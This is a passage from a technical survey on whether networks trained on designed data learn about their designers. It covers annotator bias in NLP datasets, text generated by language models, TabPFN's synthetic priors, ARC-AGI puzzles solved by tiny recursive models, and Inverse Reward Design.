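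Zhang and colleagues note that their agent represents broad skill, not what a particular partner intends to do. The partners in their population had all learned to maximise the same reward, so the agent had little reason to infer their goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how this can cause problems with human partners. In one Overcooked kitchen, players can make soup from onions or tomatoes, but tomato soup takes many extra moves. Self-play agents therefore all make onion soup, even when their conventions differ. An agent trained with such a population by Fictitious Co-Play spoiled the plan of a human who wanted to make tomato soup. The paper recommends adding partners with other preferences to the population, even if those preferences earn fewer points.

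## Question datasets written by a few annotators

Researchers often train and test language models on datasets of questions written by a few dozen or a few hundred people. These *annotators*, usually paid workers recruited online, are task designers because they choose each question and its correct answer. The researchers who build the dataset are also designers, since they write the annotators' instructions. A network trained on such a dataset therefore learns from many annotators who all followed the same instructions.

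*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined differences between annotators in three datasets. For MNLI, annotators read a sentence and wrote a second one that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. For OpenBookQA, they wrote a multiple-choice question, including the wrong answers, based on a scientific fact. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions that linked two given concepts.

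In all three datasets, a few people did much of the writing. The researchers trained BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large body of text, to answer the questions, once with the original data and once with a code for the annotator's identity added to every example.

| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Share by the five most productive | Accuracy without identity | Accuracy with identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
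| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% |

The gains for MNLI and OpenBookQA were statistically significant, but the gain for CommonsenseQA was not ($p=0.12$).

### What an identity label adds

A label identifying the annotator gives an ideal predictor $I(Z;Y\mid X)$ of extra information, which is the mutual information between the annotator $Z$ and the correct answer $Y$ once the question's text $X$ is known. This is zero if all annotators have the same habits, or if their habits differ but the text already reveals who wrote it. A small gain from the label can therefore mean either that the annotator doesn't matter or that the network can already infer the annotator from the text.

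Geva and colleagues also trained BERT to predict from the text who wrote each example, choosing among each dataset's five most productive annotators and "other". Its F1 scores for the five named annotators were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA and below 0.5 on MNLI. On OpenBookQA, it scored 0.8 for the most productive annotator, who had written 24% of the dataset. So the annotator label may have helped little with CommonsenseQA because the wording already identified most of the annotators.

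Geva and colleagues used one network to recognise annotators and another to answer questions, and they didn't probe the answering network for the annotator's identity.

### New annotators

They also tested how well BERT answered questions written by people whose work it had not seen in training. For each dataset, they formed five groups of five less productive annotators, held out one group at a time, and compared BERT's accuracy on that group's examples with its accuracy on a random sample of the same size.

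For OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for every group, by 12 to 23 points, though the individual figures are imprecise because some groups had written only about 50 questions. For CommonsenseQA, the change ranged from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of 6, but repeated runs differed too much for these results to show much. For MNLI, the change ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 2.5.

Accuracy may drop on new annotators' questions because the network relied on the habits of familiar annotators, or because the new annotators wrote harder questions. To separate the two explanations, Geva and colleagues held out the questions of one of the five most productive annotators at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of them into the training set, removing the same number of other questions to keep its size constant. These examples should improve accuracy on the annotator's remaining questions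 a lot if the style was merely unfamiliar, but only a little if the questions are inherently hard.

In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for all five annotators once BERT was given examples of their work. Three of the five in CommonsenseQA had written questions that were easier than average for BERT before it saw any of their work, and examples still improved its accuracy on them. In MNLI the changes were marginal, so the differences between annotators seem to come mostly from difficulty. The researchers suggest that MNLI's size and its more even spread of work across annotators made the network less sensitive to any one of them.

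The control rules out difficulty better than it isolates style, because moving some of an annotator's questions into training could also have taught BERT some of the content it needed for the rest, if the annotator wrote several questions about related facts.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) followed the advice to keep some annotators out of the training data. Its annotators wrote hypotheses as in MNLI, but tried to write ones that a language model would misjudge. Before training on any of this data, a transformer called RoBERTa correctly classified 31.1% of the whole test set and 31.4% of the part written by the reserved annotators. After training on all of the training data, it scored 53.7% and 49.7%. Other networks showed similar gaps of 3 to 5 points.

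The reserved annotators thus don't appear to have written harder examples, and the gap appeared only after the network was trained on other annotators' work. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a network that does no better than chance (33%) might score equally badly on hard and very hard examples.

### What all annotators have in common

An identity label carries information only about what differs between annotators. If every annotator begins questions with "how long" because the instructions did, the label carries no information about that habit. Reserving some annotators for the test set doesn't expose the habit either, since they read the same instructions. The dataset's designers are like the lone puzzle author in this way, because their habits are constant throughout the data.

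Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for such habits in 14 other datasets, most of them for question answering. Instructions to annotators usually include sample questions, about eight on average in these datasets. The researchers identified by hand the most frequent word pattern in each set of samples, then searched the collected data for it. They call the influence of these samples *instruction bias*.

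On average, 72.7% of the sample questions and 60.5% of the collected questions followed the dominant pattern. Among questions about the duration of events in the MC-TACO dataset, all three samples and 87.6% of the collected questions used "how long". Sometimes the annotators exaggerated the pattern. In Quoref, a dataset about working out who or what a text refers to, 36% of the samples and almost 60% of the collected questions asked for a name in a particular way.

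Some patterns would be common even without the samples, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration and "what is" can begin a question about almost anything. To test the samples' effect, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions for MC-TACO and Quoref from the original instructions, with and without the samples. The share of duration questions that used "how long" was 38% without samples and 68% with them. For Quoref's pattern, the share rose from 8% to 32%. The group was small, but this is the most direct evidence that the samples caused part of the repetition. It also suggests that "how long" would have been frequent without them.

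The researchers then trained networks only on questions that followed the dominant pattern. The effect was largest in DROP, a numerical reasoning dataset where the pattern is "how many" followed by one of a few words such as "yards" or "touchdowns". The network trained on these questions scored 75.7 out of 100 on test questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the others. The network trained on the full dataset scored 76.0 and 78.9, respectively.

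The questions without the pattern were evidently not harder, since once the network had trained on similar questions, it did slightly better on them than on questions with the pattern. The improvement came from covering these questions in training, not just from the larger training set, because the score on questions with the pattern hardly changed. For Quoref, some of the gap remained even after full training, with scores of 86.7 on questions with the pattern and 73.1 on those without it.

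An older finding fits the same explanation. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes a classifier that was given only the hypotheses from MNLI and a similar dataset, SNLI. Even without the sentences that the hypotheses were supposed to follow from or contradict, it did much better than always choosing the most common label. The paper attributes this to the way the task was presented to annotators, which led many of them to the same solutions. For example, an annotator can contradict a caption about people doing something by writing that they are asleep.

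### One language model as the author

Language models now write many datasets that annotators would once have written, which makes a dataset with a single author easy to produce. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral each write a version of part of SNLI, using almost exactly the instructions that its annotators had received. The researchers then trained BERT to classify the hypotheses without the premises. BERT was right 72% of the time on the human version and between 86% and 96% on the models' versions.

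The models often repeated themselves. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 examples, usually as a contradiction. A much simpler classifier, which only adds up the evidence from individual words, was right more than 60% of the time on each model's version when limited to ten words. With the same limit on the human version, it did barely better than always choosing the most common label.

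Some of these habits came from the instructions. "Someone" and "catch" were strong signs of a neutral hypothesis in Llama's data, and both words appear in the neutral example in the prompt. After training on human hypotheses, BERT scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on new human ones. This suggests that GPT-4 had many of the same habits as the annotators and followed them more consistently. It could have picked them up from the shared instructions or from the human writing it had learned from. Copying is less likely, since the wording overlapped little and a manual review of thousands of examples found different content.

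The comparison doesn't isolate the number of authors. The human annotators could ask questions about the task and were told, in a list of frequently asked questions, not to reuse sentences. Each model wrote for one premise at a time, without access to what it had already written. Instructions may also affect models differently from people. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 language models as labellers of hate speech and found that small changes in the instructions' wording strongly affected their labels.

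A network that trains on one model's writing picks up that model's habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, and 88.9% of the time when the words were shuffled. They then trained two copies of the same Qwen model, one on answers by Llama and the other on answers by Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies' answers apart with 98.9% accuracy.

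A classifier could tell Llama's texts from Gemma's 96.5% of the time before the two networks were trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues, but only 59.8% of the time afterward. Guessing would give 50%. We would expect these results if a network absorbs a single author into its learned prior. But they cover only the text the networks write, which would look the same if a network had instead stored a description of ChatGPT and imitated it.

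Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, directly varied the number of authors. They took a dataset of questions with human answers and replaced the answers with ones written by either one language model or four. They then trained Llama models of two sizes on each version and measured how well the trained models predicted new human answers. Those trained on answers from four models predicted them better than those trained on answers from one.

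However, the single source was always a Llama model, and in some comparisons it was the same model that the researchers then trained. Having one author was therefore confounded with having an author much like the learner, from which it had little to learn. Training on four single-source datasets, one from each of the four models, would separate these effects. The researchers also didn't test whether the networks trained on four authors represented which one had written an answer.

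### Habits or purposes

These networks only needed to learn that certain words go with certain answers, not why an annotator wrote a question. The ten-word classifier proves this for part of the effect, because it contains only a weight for each combination of word and label. BERT could have learned something richer, but its accuracy doesn't show that it did.

We also can't learn much about purposes from an annotator's identity, because everyone who worked on a dataset had the same assignment. Adversarial NLI is the clearest case. All its annotators had the explicit goal of fooling a language model and received a bonus when they succeeded. That goal can't explain the gap between familiar and held-out annotators, since both groups had it. A network could still use the goal by learning to give less weight to the obvious answer, but it could also learn this as a pattern in the dataset, without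 representing anyone who wants to mislead it.

Annotators may still differ in their private aims. One may take pride in a clever question while another wants to finish quickly. When annotators label existing text, their opinions can also affect the labels. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) cites evidence that political views affect which comments people judge to be toxic, and that models inherit the biases of unrepresentative groups of annotators. An identity label could help predict such judgements, but it wouldn't be enough for a network to determine whether an annotator had a different aim, opinion or reading of the instructions.

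BERT's earlier training limits the conclusions further. It had learned from text by many authors before it saw any annotator's questions, so it may already have been able to tell writers apart. Researchers who found a representation of the annotator in BERT would have to check whether it was there before the training on questions began. Earlier training may also make a network less dependent on the dataset's habits. When Parmar and colleagues trained two networks only on Quoref questions with the dominant pattern, the smaller one lost about 20 points on other questions and the larger one lost 11. They suggest that the larger network had acquired more knowledge and skills beforehand.

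Training a network from scratch would avoid the problem, but OpenBookQA's 5,457 questions are far too few to learn English from. The experiment would need tasks that a network can learn without first training on human text.

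## Tabular data and puzzles from a single designed source

Without first training them on human text, researchers have trained networks to fill in tables of numbers and to solve puzzles made of coloured grids. In both cases, a small group of people is responsible for nearly everything the network learns from. For the tables, the group wrote a program that generates them at random, while for the puzzles, people write each one individually.

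### A program that samples datasets

Suppose a hospital keeps a table with one row per patient and columns for age, blood pressure and so on. The last column records whether the patient had a certain complication, and it is still empty for recent patients. The usual approach is to train a new model on the complete rows. A *prior-data fitted network*, or PFN, takes the whole table as input and predicts the missing entries without changing its weights. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues introduced these networks in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) and trained them only on artificial data.

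The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which handles tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the program that generates its training data. For each dataset, the program picks general properties at random, such as the number of rows and columns, and then generates a random graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. It gives each arrow a function, which may be a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts values into categories, and adds random noise to the function's output.

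To make a row, the program feeds random numbers into the graph's starting points and computes the values at the other points. Some points in the graph become the table's columns, and one becomes the target, the column to predict. Finally, the program distorts or rounds some columns to make the table look more like a real one. TabPFN trained on about 100 million of these datasets. Hollmann and colleagues chose the ranges of all these random draws to cover the situations they expected in real tables.

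During training, some of the target values are hidden and the network has to predict them. Let $D$ be the rows with visible targets, and let $x$ be the other entries of a row whose target $y$ is hidden. If a network with weights $w$ gives the correct value the probability $q_w(y\mid x,D)$, training minimises

$$\ell(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_w(y\mid x,D)\big],$$

where the average runs over the datasets that the program generates. To see what the best network would do, collect all the datasets the program could generate that share the same $D$ and $x$. They still differ in $y$, and each value occurs with some frequency $p(y\mid x,D)$. The network must give the same answer for all of them, so its average loss in this group is

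$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x,D)\log q_w(y\mid x,D)=H(p)+D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_w).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ doesn't depend on the network. The second term is zero only if the network's probabilities match the frequencies. Now write $\xi$ for the mechanism behind a dataset, meaning the graph with all its functions. The frequencies are

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\xi)\,p(\xi\mid x,D)\,d\xi,$$

which is the formula for a latent variable again, with the mechanism as the thing to infer.

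### One prediction, step by step

A much simpler program shows what the network infers and what it stores. Suppose the program makes tables with one yes-or-no column and a yes-or-no target. In half the tables the target matches the column in 90% of rows, and in the other half the target is a coin toss. The network receives three complete rows, all with the target matching the column, and a fourth row with "yes" in the column and no target.

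Three agreements have a probability of $0.9^3=0.729$ if the column matters and $0.5^3=0.125$ if it doesn't, so the probability that the column matters rises from 50% to 85%. The network should predict "yes" for the fourth row with a probability of $0.85\times 0.9+0.15\times 0.5$, or about 84%.

Now suppose the authors had written the program so that the column matters in only 1% of tables. Given the same four rows, the network should predict "yes" with only 52% probability. The network has to infer from the rows whether the column matters, because that varies from table to table. But the authors chose how often columns matter just once, so the network can store that frequency in its weights.

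This choice matters less as the number of rows grows. After 13 agreeing rows, the predictions under the two programs would be 90% and 88%. In *Learning to Infer*, Li and Yang (2026) prove something similar for a related kind of network. Under certain conditions, as the dataset grows, the network's estimates approach those of maximum likelihood, a classical method that uses no prior.

But neither program ever makes a table in which the target is usually the *opposite* of the column. If the hospital's table is like that, the best predictor under either program will treat the target as a coin toss and predict 50%, even after a thousand rows, although a person would soon spot the pattern.

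TabPFN doesn't carry out these steps one by one. As Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain, a PFN produces its prediction without first computing a posterior over mechanisms. They count it as a drawback that this hides the mechanism from the user. In version 3, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the last step of a classification compares the new row with every complete row and averages their labels,

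$$p=\sum_{n}\alpha_n\,y_n,$$

where $\alpha_n$ is larger for rows that the network treats as more similar. (The network computes several such averages and combines them.) The labels $y_n$ come from the table at hand. The authors' choices affect the answer only through what the network has learned to treat as similar.

### How closely the networks follow the program

Müller and colleagues tested their first PFNs on Gaussian processes, statistical models of smooth curves for which the exact Bayesian prediction is known. The network's predictions and margins of error were nearly identical to the exact ones. When the smoothness and scale of the curves varied between datasets, no exact solution was available, but the network still had a lower loss than two standard approximations and was more than 200 times faster.

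Because two good methods can agree simply by both being right, *Universal priors* (2026) chooses training distributions for which even the exact Bayesian estimator makes sizeable errors. The trained transformer still stayed very close to that estimator, so it seems to make much the same errors.

*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) gives a different, non-Bayesian explanation of why PFNs become more accurate when they receive larger datasets, which Nagler considers surprising. It treats the network as a predictor that its developers tuned in advance. On this account too, the developers' choices enter the weights through training and stay there.

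### Tables that the program doesn't cover

Real tables come from sources other than the program, so every practical use of a PFN is like testing a network that has absorbed one designer on tasks from another. PFNs do well on most tables. Hollmann and colleagues report that, on classification tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform an ensemble of conventional methods tuned for four hours. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the strongest variant of the September 2026 version wins 96% of comparisons with the best conventional method on TabArena, a standard benchmark. Both results come from the developers themselves.

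The networks do worse where the program has gaps. Prior Labs found that version 2.5 performed well on most wave-like data but poorly on rapid oscillations. The company changed the sine functions in its program, and version 3 performed well at all frequencies. Version 3 also has a new architecture, so the improvement may not come only from the change to the program.

*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison, using networks that estimate the effect of a treatment. The experimenters generated test data under one set of assumptions about how the treatment, the outcome and unmeasured causes are connected. A network trained under different assumptions consistently made larger errors than one trained under the same assumptions.

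A mismatch can also make a network's uncertainty estimates wrong. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) warns that its network's bounds may be miscalibrated if the program doesn't cover the mechanism behind the data. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also links TabPFN's uncertainty to the designed prior.

Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that common PFN programs do not generate a table's columns and target independently, so the columns alone are evidence about the mechanism. This can help the network by letting it learn from rows without a target. But if no mechanism in the program fits the real table, the network may favour one that explains the columns well over one that predicts the target well.

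One remedy is to make the generating program broader. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) found that a generator that is too broad does less harm than one that looks realistic but is slightly wrong. Prior Labs also broadened its training tasks, because earlier networks of this kind fell behind well-tuned conventional methods when the rows to predict came from a new hospital or a later period. It added tasks with time order and shifting conditions for version 3, and tables whose test rows come from a new group for version 3.5.

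Version 3.5 ranks first overall on BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes such tables. Ensembles of tuned conventional networks still do better on tables that have new groups, are ordered by time or are very large, although version 3.5 matches them on the first two kinds when the tables have at most 100,000 rows. Version 3.5 has about four times as many parameters as version 3, so the changes to the program can't explain all of the improvement.

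Another remedy is to add real tables, which many people collected for many purposes. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists a variant called Real-TabPFN, whose developers continued its training on real data. Prior Labs reports that version 3, which trained only on artificial tables, beat an ensemble of a later Real-TabPFN by 72 Elo points on TabArena, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. Again the architecture had changed, but the result shows that a network can predict real tables well without training on any.

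Prior Labs aims to cover the tables that its users have, and when it finds a weakness in the program, it revises the program before training the next network. Within one version, the program draws every dataset by the same procedure, regardless of its earlier draws or the network's performance. A network that stored the company's purpose would therefore predict the hidden values no better than one that stored the program's frequencies.

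### Puzzles that people write by hand

In an ARC-AGI puzzle, two or three pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a rule, and the solver has to apply it to one or two further grids. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. François Chollet introduced the puzzles in 2019, and a small team wrote the second version, ARC-AGI-2. The writers want puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI.

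Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, trained a network with only 7 million parameters on these puzzles from scratch. Her Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, produces an answer and then revises it repeatedly. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the current answer and $z$ a set of numbers that the network uses as working notes. A small network $f$ with two layers first updates the notes six times and then updates the answer once:

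$$z\leftarrow f(x,y,z)\quad\text{(six times)},\qquad y\leftarrow f(y,z).$$

The same network does both jobs, and which one it does depends on whether $x$ is included in the input. It goes through this cycle three times. During training, the training procedure then compares the answer with the correct grid and changes the weights slightly, and the next attempt starts from the latest $y$ and $z$. The network makes up to 16 attempts at each puzzle.

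TRM simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has two networks and 27 million parameters. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, that attributed most of HRM's success to these repeated attempts. They raised its accuracy from 19% to 39%, while its two-network design scored only about 3 points higher than an ordinary network.

The training data consists of only 800 puzzles for ARC-AGI-1 or 1,120 for ARC-AGI-2, plus 160 from a related collection. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle by swapping colours and by rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids. At test time, the network attempts all the altered versions, and the most common result becomes the final answer.

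These alterations also limit which of the writers' habits the network can absorb. Even if a writer usually draws containers in blue and lets objects fall downwards, the altered puzzles have containers of every colour and objects that fall in every direction. An experimenter who alters puzzles this way becomes a second designer, whose choice to treat colour and direction as irrelevant is constant throughout the data.

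The network also receives a learned vector for each altered version of each puzzle. The training data includes the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles, but not the answers to their test grids, so training can store information about a puzzle's rule in its vector. TabPFN instead infers the mechanism behind a new table without changing its weights. So whether a network infers something from a sample or stores it depends partly on how the experimenter sets up the training, and not only on whether that thing varies.

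Jolicoeur-Martineau compares TRM with other systems, all of which had two tries at each test grid.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that answers in one pass | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not known | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok-4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Special-purpose system built on Grok-4 | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |

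The TRM scores are for the public evaluation puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's report, repeats them in rounded form. The competition awarded the TRM paper first prize. Far larger models have since scored much higher on both versions.

### A designer who reacts

TabPFN's program may draw two similar datasets in a row, because it keeps no record of what it has drawn. A puzzle writer remembers earlier puzzles and tries not to repeat them. Suppose a source has 1,000 equally likely rules and has produced 800 puzzles. The chance that the next puzzle reuses an earlier rule is about 55% if the source draws rules at random, and zero if it never repeats a rule.

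A network that only predicts rules it saw in training would do well on puzzles from the random source and badly on the writer's. It could do better by learning elements that many rules share, such as symmetry or counting, and predicting new combinations of them. It wouldn't need to represent someone avoiding repetition, and it would get little evidence of that anyway, because it learns from the puzzles one at a time in shuffled order.

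Task designers also react to solvers. The ARC-AGI-2 team chose tasks that would resist the methods that had worked on ARC-AGI-1. Every system in the table scores much lower on the second version, possibly because the designers' aim had changed, because the puzzles are harder in general, or both. These explanations overlap, since selecting puzzles that existing methods fail also makes the set harder for similar methods.

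TRM appeared after ARC-AGI-2, so the team can't have chosen the puzzles to defeat TRM in particular, yet its score is more than four-fifths lower on the second version than on the first. Either the new puzzles are harder in general, or TRM shares weaknesses with the solvers the team had in mind. Unfamiliarity could also play a part, although TRM trained on public puzzles from the second version before being tested on it.

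To help separate these explanations, an experimenter could pair puzzles from the two versions that people solve equally often and equally fast. If networks still did worse on the newer puzzle in each pair, difficulty for people couldn't account for the gap, and selection against machines would be a more plausible cause. The same team could also write new puzzles at several levels of difficulty without testing them on any solver. This would show how much scores fall when difficulty rises but the writers aren't trying to defeat existing methods.

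An experimenter could test for unfamiliarity by moving some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles into the training set, as Geva and colleagues did with annotators' questions. If the network then improved quickly on the remaining ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, that would suggest it had relied on regularities of the older puzzles.

### The intended rule and the person who intended it

As with the number puzzles, a solver can look for a rule that fits an ARC puzzle without representing its writer, even though the correct answer is the one the writer intended. The solver needs only the grids to check a rule against the examples, and can use a general preference for simple rules to choose between those that fit.

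TRM's results on other puzzles fit this view. When Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM on Sudokus, it solved 74.7% of a very difficult test set, and a variant without attention solved 87.4%. Trained on large mazes, TRM found the shortest path in 85.3% of them. The rules of Sudoku determine the solution, and a procedure generated the mazes, so knowing someone's intentions couldn't help with either. TRM evidently doesn't need a model of a person to solve these puzzles, though it might still acquire one when it trains on ARC.

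A model of the writer could help when the examples fit several rules. Suppose each of three example grids contains three shapes, and the output recolours a shape that is both the largest and the leftmost. If a program had placed the shapes at random, this coincidence would have a probability of 1 in 27 whether the rule was about size or position, so it wouldn't favour either rule. But a careful writer whose rule was "leftmost" would expect solvers to think of size first, and would include an example in which the leftmost shape is small. If the writer is careful, the coincidence therefore suggests that the rule is about size.

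A network could absorb this too, as a habit of choosing size whenever size and position both fit. But it would need enough training puzzles with that ambiguity, and a separate habit for every other pair of features. A network that represented the writer as someone who wants to avoid misunderstandings could handle pairs it had never seen. So a fixed-purpose model might be more useful for ARC, with its hundreds of puzzles, than for TabPFN, with its 100 million datasets, though it would probably be harder to learn from so few puzzles.

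Researchers have looked inside these networks, but the work described here does not address whether the networks represent the people who wrote the puzzles or the program. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) cites a mechanistic analysis of whether HRM reasons or guesses, and another that describes TRM's recursion as a search among attractors, the states in which a repeated computation tends to settle. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites later work, including a study of when such models finish computing. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examines the vectors that identify individual puzzles. For TabPFN, Hollmann and colleagues provide a method for measuring how much each column contributes to a prediction.

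## One designer with a fixed purpose in changing circumstances

A designer with a constant goal may have to change the tasks when circumstances change, so knowing the goal can improve predictions even if one designer made every task. This is probably the best objection to the view that inferring intentions helps only when designers vary.

Suppose a designer makes puzzles on square grids and wants half the solvers to succeed. The designer chooses the size of the grid and the minutes of extra time, and the share of solvers who succeed is

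$$\text{success}=1-0.1\cdot\text{size}+0.05\cdot\text{time}.$$

In training, the designer always chooses size 6 and time 2, which gives $1-0.6+0.1=0.5$. One learner stores these two numbers as habits, while another stores the designer's goal and the formula. Then the magazine that prints the puzzles stops accepting grids larger than 5, and both learners have to predict the next puzzle.

At size 5, half the solvers succeed if they get no extra time. More than half would succeed with extra time or on a smaller grid, so the goal model predicts size 5 and time 0. The learner of habits has to give up size 6 but has no reason to change the time, so it predicts time 2, at which 60% would succeed. The designer and the goal have not changed, yet the learner that represents the goal predicts better.

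However, training doesn't favour the learner that models the goal. Both learners predict size 6 and time 2 for every training puzzle, and if each gives those settings a probability of 95%, each has a loss of 0.07 bits per puzzle. The goal model is also more complicated. The goal alone doesn't determine the settings, because size 7 with time 4 and size 8 with time 6 would also let half the solvers succeed. The first learner therefore needs the goal, the formula and the designer's habit of choosing size 6, whereas the other needs only the designer's habits of choosing size 6 and time 2. If networks have the bias towards simplicity that Wurgaft and colleagues assume, they should learn the habits.

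The training puzzles don't even determine the designer's goal. The designer might want the size to be three times the time, or might want the two numbers to add up to 8. At size 5, the first goal requires a time of 1⅔ minutes and the second requires 3 minutes. A network that picked the right goal would have to get it from somewhere other than these puzzles.

### How much variety a goal model needs

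Suppose that some training puzzles had to allow at least 4 minutes, and the designer responded with size 7. That rules out the ratio and the sum, but half the solvers still succeed. A learner with the right goal can now predict time 0 for size 5, although no training puzzle had that size.

A learner can do the same if it has only noticed that the size is always 5 plus half the time, a rule that doesn't involve success. We can distinguish this rule from the goal only if the solvers change. If more experienced solvers succeed at a rate of $1.2-0.1\cdot\text{size}+0.05\cdot\text{time}$, the designer should give them size 8 with time 2, but the rule still gives size 6, at which 70% of them would succeed.

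A plain table of cases can match the goal model too, if training covers enough cases. Suppose the size limit and the minimum time each take ten values, giving 100 equally common combinations. A table with one entry per combination predicts as well as the goal model once every combination has occurred. After $N$ training puzzles, the probability that the next one has a new combination is $0.99^N$. This is 37% after 100 puzzles and 0.7% after 500, by which point the goal model has almost no advantage.

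Six restrictions with ten possible values each give a million combinations, so after 500 puzzles almost every new puzzle is unfamiliar. The ToMnet's mazes have billions of arrangements, so almost every new maze would be unfamiliar too, even if every agent wanted the same object.

A learner can therefore gain from representing a single designer's goal only if the training data is varied enough to reveal that goal but doesn't already cover nearly all the circumstances in which the learner will have to predict.

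Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that models fitted to people's past decisions stop working when a new policy changes which decisions are best for them. For example, an investor's past trades don't show how they will respond to a new tax on trading. To predict the response, an economist needs to know what the investor gains from each trade.

### A robot that infers what its designer meant

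*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a learner that does represent its only designer. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward function (a rule for scoring the robot's behaviour) that favours short routes and penalises grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the function gives no sensible score for it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through lava.

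The researchers' robot instead treats the written reward as evidence of what Alice wanted. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights that Alice wrote for the different kinds of terrain, $w^*$ the weights she intended, and $\tilde{M}$ the training environment she had in mind. A robot that followed $\tilde{w}$ in that environment would cross each kind of terrain a certain number of times on average, and $\tilde{\phi}$ lists these averages. The researchers assume that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would like in the training environment:

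$$P(\tilde{w}\mid w^*,\tilde{M})\propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\big).$$

The constant $\beta$ expresses how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over her intended reward:

$$P(w^*\mid\tilde{w},\tilde{M})\propto\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\big)}{\tilde{Z}(w^*)}\,P(w^*),$$

where $\tilde{Z}(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

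The training environment has no lava, so the entry for lava in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero whatever reward Alice writes. The intended weight for lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and $\tilde{Z}$. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for lava is the same as the prior, and the robot is as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw her reward. It does learn about grass and dirt, because those affect its route in training.

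The robot draws several possible sets of weights from the posterior and picks a route that does well even under the least favourable set. Since lava might be very bad, the robot goes around it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, the robot could recognise lava as a separate terrain. In another, two sensors agreed throughout training but disagreed about lava, which one read as the target and the other as grass. The robot that inferred Alice's intention entered lava less often than one that took her reward literally, and it reliably avoided lava in these simple versions.

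In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of its terrain type. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward used these numbers directly. When the reward depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target, all the methods did worse, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The robot had one designer and one written reward, so inferring a designer's intentions can be useful even when there is only one designer. But the researchers programmed the model of the designer by hand. They supplied the equation linking Alice's wishes to her reward, and the robot knew which environment she had designed the reward for. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, also takes as given the set of rewards the designer could have written and the behaviour each would produce. A network that learns from a stream of tasks would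 have to discover all this itself, or find a simpler way to predict well.

Some of the robot's success also comes from its caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid even an unexpected pot of gold. They compared it with a robot that took the reward literally, but a robot that avoided unfamiliar terrain without any model of Alice might also have done well.

In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) left more of the work to training. Their network learns from demonstrations of many related tasks. A household robot, for instance, should always avoid obstacles and keep its distance from people, but it has to go to different places. Training looks for weights $\theta$ from which the network can reach a good reward function for a new task $\mathcal{T}$ after a few small adjustments. With one adjustment,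 the new weights are

$$\phi_{\mathcal{T}}=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta),$$

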